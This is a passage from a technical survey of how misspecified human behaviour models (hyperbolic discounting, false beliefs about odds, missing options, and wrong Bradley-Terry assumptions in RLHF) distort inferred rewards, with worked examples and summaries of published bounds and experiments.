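The discount theorem and Hong and colleagues' bound both assume that people discount exponentially, so that each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. A large body of behavioural research suggests that *hyperbolic discounting* describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a higher k means less patience. The weight drops steeply at first and then levels off. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

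Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the problem with a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the full plan is at first worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying a membership looks worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

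Her behaviour depends on how she deals with her own inconsistency. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* one buys the membership intending to exercise, but then goes home. A *sophisticated* one foresees that she won't exercise, so she doesn't buy. The three would behave alike under exponential discounting.

Consider a naive person who makes Boltzmann-style mistakes with β = 1. She buys a gym membership 73% of the time and, once at the gym, exercises 27% of the time. Suppose the learner knows β and that going home is worth 0, but assumes exponential discounting. Whatever discount rate it uses, it will infer that buying a membership is worth 1 in itself, when the true value is −1, and that exercising isn't worth the effort. An assistant acting on this would buy her memberships and never take her to the gym.

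The size of this error is harder to determine. A STARC distance needs a single ordering of policies, but a hyperbolic discounter orders them differently before and after she buys. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that in this setting there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another. Somebody has to decide whether to use her preferences at the start or her preferences at the gym, and her behaviour alone doesn't settle that.

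Knowing exactly how the person discounts doesn't solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate prove this for Boltzmann versions of all three types, in nearly every environment that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. For any true reward, there is another that leads to the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting at a rate γ, unless γ equals the weight the person gives to the next step. With k = 1 that weight is 0.5, so a planner that discounts at a rate of 0.9 has no guarantee that the inferred reward will give it the right optimal policies.

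In the park example, adding 50 to the first step of the detour and subtracting 100 from the second does not change the detour's value for a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1. At an exponential rate of 0.9, it makes the detour worth 40 less. By the earlier triangle argument, no assumed model can guarantee an error below 0.5 at that rate. Skalse and Abate leave the general question of a wrong discount function to future work.

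Evans and colleagues let the learner infer the type of discounting along with the preferences. Their model assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise, the discount rate k and type of person (naive, sophisticated or consistent). In one test, someone chooses where to eat on three occasions. He ends up at a doughnut shop twice, and once he takes a long way round to a vegetarian café, avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct route. A model without time inconsistency infers that he prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, because the long way round suggests he was trying to avoid temptation.

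Of 50 people who saw the same three choices, 54% also thought he preferred the café. That is weak support, since the margin of error was seven percentage points and there were no true preferences to compare the answers with. The model's 0.59 also depends on its prior probability of random mistakes.

In another experiment, people saw a single walk that ended at the farther of two doughnut shops, with no information about the walker's tastes or knowledge. Here too, they suggested more often that he liked the farther shop better or didn't know the nearer one was open than that he was time-inconsistent.

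## Misjudging what the person believes about consequences and options

People choose based on what they believe their actions will do and which options they know about, and a learner can misjudge either. For example, a man who walks to the farther of two doughnut shops may not know that the nearer one is open.

Suppose the commuter believes that hurrying at the junction gets her to the office early 85% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. The junction route is really worth 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75 to her, less than the direct train's 7.2, but she expects 7.65 from it and takes it on 61% of mornings. Suppose also that the learner uses the true odds, assumes she does too, and infers the on-time reward from her choice of route. To fit the 61%, it has to set that reward at 7 instead of 8, which lowers its value for the direct train to 6.3. An assistant relying on these values would send her through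 the junction every day, and she would lose 0.45 a morning compared with taking the direct train.

The learner would have avoided this error by using her estimate of 85% to infer the reward and the true figure of 75% to plan. Hong and colleagues cite Reddy and colleagues, who found in 2018 that learning a person's beliefs about how the world works made the inferred reward more accurate.

### No tolerance for wrong odds

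Skalse and Abate prove a theorem about wrong transition probabilities that closely resembles their theorem about wrong discount rates. It applies to any behavioural model whose predictions don't change under next-state redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. All three standard models meet this condition. If the learner assumes one set of transition probabilities and the person acts on another, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This is true however small the difference is, even if it affects only one action in one state, and whichever transition probabilities the STARC distance uses.

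An example with two outcomes shows why. Suppose the commuter can take a shortcut through a gate that is sometimes locked. Finding it open is worth 10 to her, finding it locked is worth −10, and her usual way is worth 0. If she believes the odds are even, the shortcut averages 0 and she is indifferent. She would be just as indifferent if the two rewards were the other way round. But if the gate is really open 60% of the time, the shortcut is worth

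0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

under the first reward function and −2 under the second. The two express opposite preferences at the true odds, so the distance between them is 1, and the rest of the proof runs as it did for discount rates.

Redistribution can also outweigh an existing preference. At the junction, if hurrying works 85% of the time, rewards of 10 for arriving early and 0 for arriving late average 8.5, and so do rewards of 34 and −136. If hurrying works only 80% of the time, the first pair averages 8 and the second averages 0. Skalse and Abate point out that one can choose the second pair to give any average at the new odds while still averaging 8.5 at the old ones. This requires solving two linear equations for two unknown rewards, and a solution exists whenever the odds differ.

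A smaller error has the same effect only if the rewards are more extreme, as with discounting. If hurrying works 84% of the time, the second pair would have to be 136 and −714 to average 0. Limiting the size of rewards therefore helps here too. If every reward lies between −10 and 10, an error of five percentage points can change the average reward for an action by at most 1. Such a limit doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes like the commuter's, which involved no extreme rewards.

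Even a learner with the right probabilities has no guarantee if someone later uses the inferred reward where the probabilities differ. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions that explain the original behaviour equally well can then be at the maximum distance of 1.

### A slippery grid

When the error in the odds is large, small rewards are enough to reverse a preference. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid whose edges wrap round, so that someone who walks off the top reappears at the bottom. On firm ground, each step goes where the person aims it. On slippery ground, a step to the right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. The reward depends only on the direction in which the person actually moves. These two reward functions have the properties Skalse and Abate describe:

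| Direction moved | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On slippery ground, a step aimed to the right averages 1 under both reward functions, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 both equal 1. A step aimed to the left averages −1 under both, and steps up or down average 0. Someone who believes the ground is slippery therefore behaves the same way whichever reward function she has. On firm ground the two lead to opposite behaviour, because the first rewards her for going right and the second for going left.

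### Rewards that ignore the outcome

The gate and the grid both rely on rewards that differ between outcomes of the same action. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, its average is the same whatever the odds of each outcome. There is then nothing to redistribute, so the proof of the theorem no longer works.

But the restriction doesn't suit someone who cares about the outcome, as the commuter does. If she believes that hurrying works 85% of the time, a restricted learner will infer that hurrying is worth 8.5 to her, when at the true odds of 75% it is worth only 7.5. The inferred reward then includes the effect of her false belief, and correcting the odds afterwards won't remove it.

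Potential shaping can also cause problems, because it too depends on the odds. Suppose we add 45 to the reward for choosing the shortcut and subtract 100 from the reward for whatever she does next if she finds the gate open. Both changes depend only on the state and the action. With a discount rate of 0.9 and even odds, the expected discounted loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45, so the changes cancel and her behaviour stays the same. If the gate is open 60% of the time, the loss is 54, which makes the shortcut 9 worse. Reversing the signs would make it 9 better. A learner that allows only rewards on states and actions can therefore still confuse rewards that imply opposite preferences at the true odds.

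### Overconfident demonstrators

People misjudge odds in systematic ways. Hong and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people overestimated their control over chance events (the *illusion of control*) and underestimated the effect of inertia on moving objects. They model the illusion of control by raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. With n = 2, a commuter who faces odds of 85:15 acts as though they were 97:3. As n grows, her belief in the most likely outcome approaches certainty.

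For a person and a learner's model that both follow the entropy formula and differ only in their transition probabilities, Hong and colleagues prove that the average KL divergence between their policies is at most

2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)².

The only new symbol is Δ. Each combination of state and action gives a sum, over all next states, of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and Δ is the largest of these sums. The proof is almost the same as the one for discount rates.

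As before, turning this into a bound on the reward error requires strong log-concavity, so the result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem. The bound is also very loose. In Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, moves did not go as intended 30% of the time. If the person believes the figure is 29%, Δ is 0.02 and the bound is 1,500 nats.

They used the same gridworlds to test the illusion of control, with demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves went astray. The more overconfident demonstrators strongly preferred the distant goal, although the route was dangerous and a safe waypoint was much closer. The learning algorithm was built on the assumption that they knew the true odds. As with short-sightedness, the error in the goal's inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the policies. In one of the three gridworlds, the error in the reward rose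 especially fast as the demonstrator's beliefs became less accurate, but so did the divergence. A false belief's effect on behaviour is therefore a better guide to the error in the inferred reward than the size of the false belief.

Someone who risks the lava to reach a goal seems to value it highly, so overconfidence should raise the estimate of the goal's value. But the highest value the learner could choose was only 1 above the true one, which left little room for overestimation.

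The second test used Lunar Lander with continuous controls and simulated pilots, who misjudged how much a unit of engine power would accelerate the craft sideways. A pilot who overestimates this uses too little power and comes down short of the pad. (An appendix to the paper describes the opposite bias, which seems to be a slip.) The learner assumed near-optimal flying and, as in the test with human players, had to infer the pad's position, here from 10,000 recorded observations and 32 possible positions. As in the gridworlds, a small divergence did not lead to a large error in the inferred position, but a craft that comes down slightly short still gives a fair idea of where the pilot was heading.

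### Learning from someone in a different environment

An expert may understand her own environment perfectly while the learner has to act in a different one. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations on a car with different technical characteristics. The paper's learner knows how often the expert visits each state, but not how likely her actions are to lead to each next state. It uses the entropy model to find a reward and a policy that reproduce those visit frequencies in its own environment. The reward depends only on the state, because how good an action is depends on where it is likely to lead.

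They compare this learner with one whose expert acts in the learner's own environment. The difference in true return between the two is at most

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where d measures the gap between the two environments in the same way that Δ measures a false belief. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, because it limits the loss from one policy in the environment where the learner fitted it, while a STARC distance covers the ranking of all policies. The bound is informative only for small mismatches. At γ = 0.9 it exceeds the largest possible difference between two policies once a probability is off by about 11 percentage points, and at γ = 0.99 about one point is enough.

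The learner may also be unable to reproduce the expert's visits. For instance, a learner on slippery ground can't walk the straight line that an expert walks on firm ground. Viano and colleagues derive a test for whether an exact match exists.

Even when the learner can match the expert's state visits, doing so can be harmful. In one of the paper's examples, the expert always tries to reach a good state, worth 1 at every later step, but some of her attempts end in a bad state worth −1. The learner's attempts never fail. If 15% of the expert's attempts fail, the standard learner matches her visits by going to the bad state on purpose 15% of the time. With γ = 0.9, its return is 6.3 instead of 9.

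Their robust algorithm avoids this by giving an imaginary opponent control of a fixed share of the moves. It repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how often the learner and the opponent, taking turns at random, visit each state.
2. Raise the reward of states that the expert visits more often than they do, and lower the reward of states that she visits less often.
3. Find the learner's best policy under the new reward, given that the opponent will always make the worst possible move.

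In the example, an opponent with a 15% share makes all the bad moves, so the learner can head for the good state every time and loses nothing.

The general guarantee is less impressive, because the robust algorithm's bound is higher than the standard algorithm's by 2(1 − α)R_max/(1 − γ)², where 1 − α is the opponent's share. Viano and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that with a suitable share the robust algorithm has the better bound when the learner can't match the expert's visits. They also describe the standard algorithm's bound as tight, but in their example the standard learner loses 2.7 at γ = 0.9, while the bound is 27.

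The experiments are the stronger evidence for the algorithm. Viano and colleagues tested it in four gridworlds and in a grid with randomly placed objects, where the reward depended on the distance to objects of certain colours. They created the mismatch by replacing up to 20% of the expert's transitions, and up to 10% of the learner's, with jumps to a random state. The standard algorithm did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one stayed closer to the best achievable return. The robust algorithm did slightly worse than the standard one in some cases where the expert's environment had little noise, because the extra protection was unnecessary there. It also outperformed the standard algorithm in a test with continuous states and actions.

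The main comparison used the value of the opponent's share that worked best, which a real user would have to guess. Performance declined much as it did for the standard algorithm when the share was too small, but suffered only slightly when it was too large. Viano and colleagues recommend half of d, based on a rough estimate of the expert's environment.

These proofs and tests don't directly cover the overconfident commuter, because their experts always know the odds they face. The commuter faces the same odds as the learner but misjudges them.

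### Options the person didn't have

A person can also know what each option leads to but lack, or fail to notice, some of the options the learner assumes she has. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A learner that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The driver who overlooks the ice in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* poses the same problem, because the learner mistakes inattention for a preference.

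The learner in Freedman and colleagues' study uses the Boltzmann-rational model, so the probability it gives to each choice depends on which other options it assumes were available. Assuming the wrong set of options can therefore reverse its conclusion about the person's reward.

Suppose the kiosk's coffee machine is broken, so the commuter can buy only tea or juice. She buys tea ten mornings in a row. The learner assumes β = 1 and starts out thinking that her true reward (1, 0.8, 0) and its opposite (−1, −0.8, 0) are equally likely. What it concludes depends on the options it thinks she had:

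| Options the learner assumes | Probability it gives to her true reward |
|---|---|
| Tea and juice (correct) | 99.97% |
| Coffee, tea and juice | 98% |
| Coffee and tea | 12% |

If the learner knows that the kiosk sells all three drinks, it wrongly treats her buying tea as evidence against coffee, but in this example it also gets stronger evidence that she prefers tea to juice. If it doesn't know that the kiosk sells juice, only the misleading comparison with coffee is left. Tea is then the worst option the learner thinks she has, so every tea purchase makes the opposite of her true reward look more likely.

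Freedman and colleagues classify errors by whether the best option was really open to the person, and by whether the learner's set of options omits real ones, includes unavailable ones, or does both. They leave out cases where the person chooses something outside the learner's set, because such a choice would show that the learner's model is wrong. They ran simulations in four 20-by-20 gridworlds, where the learner had to infer how a person felt about lava and about taking longer. Each simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her. The researchers drew the sets of routes at random and ran 24 cases for each type of error. They measured regret against a learner that knew the real options, so negative regret means that the error happened to help.

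| Best option open to the person? | Learner's assumed options | Mean regret | Usual effect on the learner's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some missing | 0.04 | Too high |
| Yes | Some extra | −0.04 | Too low |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 | Too high |
| No | Some extra | 0.23 | Too low |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 | No clear pattern |

The median regret was zero for every type, so most errors did not make the learner's final policy any worse. The last type, which includes the learner that doesn't know about the juice, was by far the most dangerous. Its largest regret was 24.7, compared with 1.6 when the best option was also unavailable to the person but the learner's set included all her real options. The case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the total for its type, so the mean of 2.06 is a rough figure. The finding that this type produces the worst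 errors is more secure, because there is a clear explanation for it. In one case, the person could choose only between two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner's set contained shorter routes with less lava but not the other poor route, so it inferred that she liked both lava and long routes.

Freedman and colleagues say that only this type of error can make the person's choice the worst in the learner's set. This holds when the person has at least two options of different value and the learner's set includes them all. It fails in their peanut example, where the shopper notices just one packet and the learner's only mistake is to add a better one.

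The near-zero results for the first two types come from a symmetry. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets. If assuming the first when the second is correct makes the learner worse off by some amount, swapping the two sets' roles makes it better off by the same amount. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely. The effects do not cancel if the learner always errs in the same direction, and people's oversights do tend to follow patterns.

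In a fifth gridworld, which tested one such pattern, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The learner treated the goal as one feature among several, so its set of possible routes also included one that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava. The person demonstrated a long route through lava because it was the best she had thought of. The learner inferred that she had rejected the safe route, and its policy earned 0.67 less than it would have with the right set of routes.

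Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options. This seems a sensible way to avoid the worst type of error, although the average benefit of 0.04 from extra options is too small to mean much in 24 cases. A larger set would not have helped in the fifth gridworld, where the learner mistakenly included a route that the person had never considered. Freedman and colleagues also suggest that the learner could look for combinations of choices and options that seem unrealistic and check them with the person. At the kiosk, that would mean asking the commuter whether she could have had coffee.

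## Fitting the wrong choice model to pairwise comparisons

Developers tune language models partly on judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices how to score answers. Further training steers the language model towards high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it close to the version it started from, called the reference model. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), one widely used assumption about these choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

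P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, which the reward model learns by maximum likelihood.

The Bradley-Terry model is a behavioural model in the same sense as the others. A judge comparing two answers is in a decision process with one state and two actions, and the model is the Boltzmann-rational policy for that process with β = 1. The choice between coffee and tea that illustrated Hong and colleagues' bound was a Bradley-Terry comparison. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), a robot first estimates a reward from Boltzmann-rational demonstrations and then refines the estimate with Bradley-Terry comparisons.

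The learner observes the judge's choices but uses the reward to rank the language model's policies, each of which gives a probability for every answer to every prompt. If every prompt is a separate one-step task, two reward functions rank these policies alike exactly when they differ only by a constant added for each prompt and a positive factor shared by all prompts. The constants cancel in r₁ − r₂, so the learner can't infer them from comparisons, but it doesn't need them to rank policies. A wrong β changes only the factor, so, as before, it doesn't affect the ranking.

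Other departures from the model can also make the inferred rewards wrong. The curve relating reward gap to choice probability may have a different shape, judges may compare something other than total reward, or the choices may come from people who want different things.

### The wrong curve

Suppose judges compare answers A and B only with a plain baseline answer, never with each other. A is better than the baseline by 1 and B by 4. The judges follow the Bradley-Terry model nine times in ten and otherwise pick at random. A learner that assumes they always follow it will explain their inconsistency by smaller gaps:

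| True gap | Share predicted without random choices | Actual share | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.4% | 2.65 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 2.94 |

The inferred rewards keep the answers in the correct order, so an assistant that can always give the best answer loses no reward. But large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, which can change how policies that mix answers rank. A policy that gives answer B 30% of the time and the baseline otherwise is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 more than the baseline, which beats giving A every time. With the inferred gaps, that policy is worth 0.79 and A is worth 0.89, so the ranking flips. A wrong curve preserves the ranking of all policies here only if it stretches or shrinks every gap by the same factor, in which case it is the Bradley-Terry curve with a different β.

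This matters for language models because the penalty stops them from always giving the top-scoring answer. Training therefore trades off a large gain on one prompt against a small gain on another, and it will undervalue the large gain.

The STARC distance in the example is only 0.05, but the same 10% of random choices can cause a much larger error. No answer can win more than 95% of the time, so the learner can't infer a reward gap larger than ln 19, or about 2.94. If A were better than the baseline by 10 and B by 10,000, the learner would infer almost no difference between them, and the distance would be almost 0.5, the maximum for two rewards that rank three options in the same order.

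If judges compared A and B directly, B would win 91% of the time, whereas the inferred gaps predict 85%, so the learner could tell that something was wrong. If judges saw all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting gaps would be 0.81 and 2.92. These are still out of proportion, but they rank the 30% policy correctly.

### Learning the curve from the data

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes only that the curve rises with the gap and is the same for every prompt and judge. It proves that the data can then determine the best policy if they include enough triangles, covering the whole range of gaps. In a triangle, judges compare a first answer with a second, the second with a third, and the first with the third. Comparisons with a single baseline contain no triangles. Triangles work because the gap between the first and third answers is the sum of the other two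 gaps, and the only distortion that preserves this sum is multiplying all the gaps by the same number.

Kallus measures the error in an inferred reward r̂ by

ρ = min √E[(a r̂(x, y) − b(x) − r(x, y))²],

where r is the true reward on a fixed scale, x is a prompt and y an answer from the reference model. The minimum runs over all positive factors a and all constants b(x), one for each prompt. This distance respects policy equivalence, since it ignores exactly the changes that leave the ordering alone. It differs from STARC at the far end, though. As the angle between the two rewards grows, ρ rises until they are perpendicular and then stays the same, so a reversed reward gets the same score as a useless one.

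His bound on the tuned policy is

‖π̂ − π∗‖₁ ≤ Cρ,

where π̂ is the policy chosen with the inferred reward, π∗ is the best policy, and the left-hand side is the average difference between their answer probabilities. Both policies have to stay within a fixed budget for moving away from the reference model. The bound assumes that the budget is tight enough to matter, that the learner's class of policies includes the best one, that reward gaps are bounded, and that the reference model gives each answer either never or with at least some minimum probability. Because reward gaps are bounded, a small policy error also means a small loss of reward.

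Under the fixed budget, a wrong β also does no harm to the tuned policy. If developers fix the strength of the penalty instead, halving all the rewards leaves the tuned policy closer to the reference policy.

The bound applies to any inferred reward, including one learned with the wrong curve, but it doesn't specify C or limit how large ρ becomes when the curve is wrong. Kallus's other theorems show that methods that learn the curve can bring ρ to zero as the data grow.

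In a simulation, he compared these methods with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and usually assumes the Bradley-Terry curve. Each of the 1,000 runs used ten possible answers and 1,000 comparisons. When the assumed curve was right, all the methods did well. He then made the true curve flatter in the middle. At the flattest setting, judges chose the better answer only 56% of the time when the rewards differed by 1, down from 98%. DPO earned less and less reward as the curve flattened, and the best of the new methods beat it throughout. One of the new methods, which kept a logistic formula in its training for convenience, also got worse.

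*Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments on control tasks. A mismatched curve distorted the reward and shifted the learned policy, both in DPO and in training with a separate reward model. The paper's method was more robust because it uses the direction of an estimated preference, not its strength.

### When preferences are nearly certain

Strong preferences cause problems even if the curve is right. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies the case where judges compare a first answer with a second and the second with a third, but never the first with the third. The Bradley-Terry model infers the odds for the missing comparison by multiplying the odds of the other two.

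Suppose the first answer beats the second 99% of the time and the second beats the third 2% of the time. The model predicts that the first will beat the third 67% of the time. If small differences in training lower the 99% to 98.01%, the prediction drops to 50%, and if they raise it to 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5%. (The paper gives 96% for the last figure, which doesn't match its own formula.) The STARC distance between the rewards behind these last two predictions is 0.30, although the models differ by only two percentage points on the first and second answers, which judges compared directly.

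Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this amplification has no limit as preferences approach certainty. The proof covers every smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric curve, so switching to another such curve won't remove the problem. For the Bradley-Terry model, they calculate that a change in one known probability more than doubles in the prediction for about 7% of possible combinations of the two known probabilities, and grows more than tenfold for only 0.3%. The serious cases are therefore confined to near-certain preferences, but people may well agree almost unanimously about a dangerous answer, for example.

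They tested this by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat another in 99% of their comparisons, and they varied how often the second beat the third. The data never compared the first with the third, but the model's probability of preferring the first swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Some swings came where the theory didn't predict them, which they think may reflect existing biases in the model or difficulties in training. They suggest asking people to rank three or more options at once, which shrinks the sensitive region but costs more.

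The measure is the sensitivity of probabilities, so it doesn't treat reward functions that order policies the same way as equivalent. For example, doubling every reward changes the probabilities but not the ordering of policies. The measure is better seen as a warning about which comparisons a learner can trust than as a bound on reward error.

### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

In robotics and games, people usually compare short stretches of behaviour, called *segments*. The standard approach applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum of the rewards in each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people also consider where a segment starts and ends. In one of their examples, one segment ends with a car speeding towards a wall, while in the other a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first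 segment has the higher sum, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

They propose that judges compare how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have certain outcomes, this is

V∗(start) − [sum of rewards + V∗(end)],

where V∗ is the best return available from a state. They call it the segment's regret, but "shortfall" avoids confusion with the regret of a learned policy. Suppose each step costs 1 until the person reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both add up to −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The shortfall is 0 for the first segment and 4 for the second, because someone who walks two steps away has to walk back, so the new model predicts that 98% of judges will prefer the first. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), which follows up this work, uses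 the same kind of example.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a simple game about a delivery van and collected 1,812 choices between segments. The average log loss was 0.57 for the shortfall model and 0.62 for the sum model, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the shortfall model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the person's actual choice, and the sum model about 54%. The shortfall model is better, but neither predicts individual choices very well.

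Using the wrong one of these models may do less harm than the example suggests. Suppose judges compare shortfalls and the learner assumes that they compare sums. It then treats minus the shortfall of each step as that step's reward, which is

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV∗(S′)] − V∗(s).

This differs from the true reward only by next-state redistribution and potential shaping, with V∗ as the potential, so its STARC distance from the true reward is zero. In the walking example, the learner would infer a reward of 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, which ranks all routes correctly.

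The inferred reward has two limitations. First, it works only in the environment it came from, because V∗ depends on the transition probabilities, discount rate and position of the goal. If the goal moved, the learner would still reward steps towards the old one. Second, comparing segments of equal length can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step. The constant is harmless if all courses of behaviour last equally long, but not if the task ends at a goal. For example, changing the penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1 would make the person avoid the goal for ever.

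Knox and colleagues use this constant to prove that comparisons of sums don't always determine the optimal policies, even when the learner correctly assumes that people compare sums. Comparisons of shortfalls do determine them if the data include every possible pair of segments infinitely often. This guarantee covers only optimal policies, so it is weaker than a STARC distance of zero.

The results with human data are consistent with this. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to a nearly optimal policy, but with fewer than 100, the shortfall model did so more often. Some of the comparisons had been collected specifically to improve the sum model's results, and without them it did worse than acting at random.

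For language models, the distinction between shortfall and reward disappears if judges compare complete answers to the same prompt and the conversation ends there, because the two answers then differ in shortfall by as much as they differ in reward. The distinction could return in a long conversation, where an answer that pleases now may leave the user worse placed for the next question.

### Many people fitted as one

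If judges all want the same thing and differ only in how carefully they choose, pooling their choices only makes the curve wrong. The 10% of random choices in the earlier example could come from one judge in ten who never reads the answers. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, handle this case by estimating each judge's consistency from background information along with the shared reward. Their analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the algorithm starts close enough to the right answer. It measures error by the Euclidean distance between parameters, which can be nonzero even when the rewards are policy-equivalent.

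The problem is harder when judges want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same β and values every answer between 0 and 1. The learner fits one reward to everyone's choices, however many there are. *Distortion* is the highest average value any allowed policy could give people, divided by the average value of the policy the learner chooses. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and the bounds describe the worst case over all populations.

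Suppose 9% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.044. With β = 5, A wins 49.5% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward ranks B slightly above A. But the average value of A is 0.09, more than twice B's 0.04. The minority's preference is over 20 times as strong, but a user's probability of choosing their preferred answer levels off as it approaches 100%, so the comparisons reflect little of that extra strength. One person whose preferences change between comparisons can produce a similar mixture.

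When the penalty for leaving the reference model plays no role, Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers. The same limit applies to RLHF however many comparisons each person makes. They also prove that the distortion of RLHF is at most D².

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper bound for RLHF (D²) |
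|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent judges make the worst case worse, because a strong preference then looks even more like a weak one.

The results for RLHF are much worse if the tuned model must stay close to the reference model. The proof uses three answers. For example, let β = 10, and suppose three people in 10,000 value answer B at 1 and the other two at 0, while everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, which usually wins. B beats C slightly more often than A does, because of the few people who prefer B, so the fitted reward ranks B above A. But the reference model almost never gives answer C, so the tuned model can effectively give only A or B. It gives B, whose average value is over 300 times lower than A's. In general, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it can be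 unbounded if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

This example works only if C appears in the comparisons about 22,000 times as often as A or B, although the reference model hardly ever produces it. Developers often compare answers from the reference model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether exponential distortion can occur in that case. In their setting, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that fitting one reward to everybody can implicitly weigh people's interests against each other, and that DPO has the same problem.

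Nash learning from human feedback looks, without fitting a reward, for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other allowed policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most D, with or without the limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, so no method can do better in the worst case.

Policy-equivalent rewards can have different distortions. Adding 1 to every value in the 9% example would leave the ordering of policies unchanged but reduce the ratio between A and B from 2.25 to 1.05. Distortion also depends only on the policy the learner chooses, so it may not reflect errors in the rest of the ranking.

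### Bounds that allow for a wrong preference model

Some recent results measure the mismatch without describing its cause. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines it as γ, the largest difference between the true choice probabilities and those of the closest Bradley-Terry model. With n options and randomly chosen pairs, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to n log n if γ is zero, but to n²/γ² for any positive γ. This result bounds the amount of data needed, not the reward error, and the requirement grows as γ shrinks towards zero, so it can't be used to measure the harm caused by the mismatch.

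*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) limits the total deviation of several feedback sources from an ideal judge, and gives upper and lower bounds on regret that grow with this total in the same way. It assumes the learner knows the ideal judge's curve. Its guarantees also don't respect policy equivalence, because they concern the probabilities of winning comparisons, which change when the reward is rescaled.

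Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, drop the Bradley-Terry assumption and aim for the policy whose answers most often beat the reference model's. Their algorithm combines an estimate of the preference model with an estimate of the reference policy. The resulting win rate falls short of the best available by at most a constant times

λ + √(v/n) + v/n + (error in reference policy) × (error in preference model),

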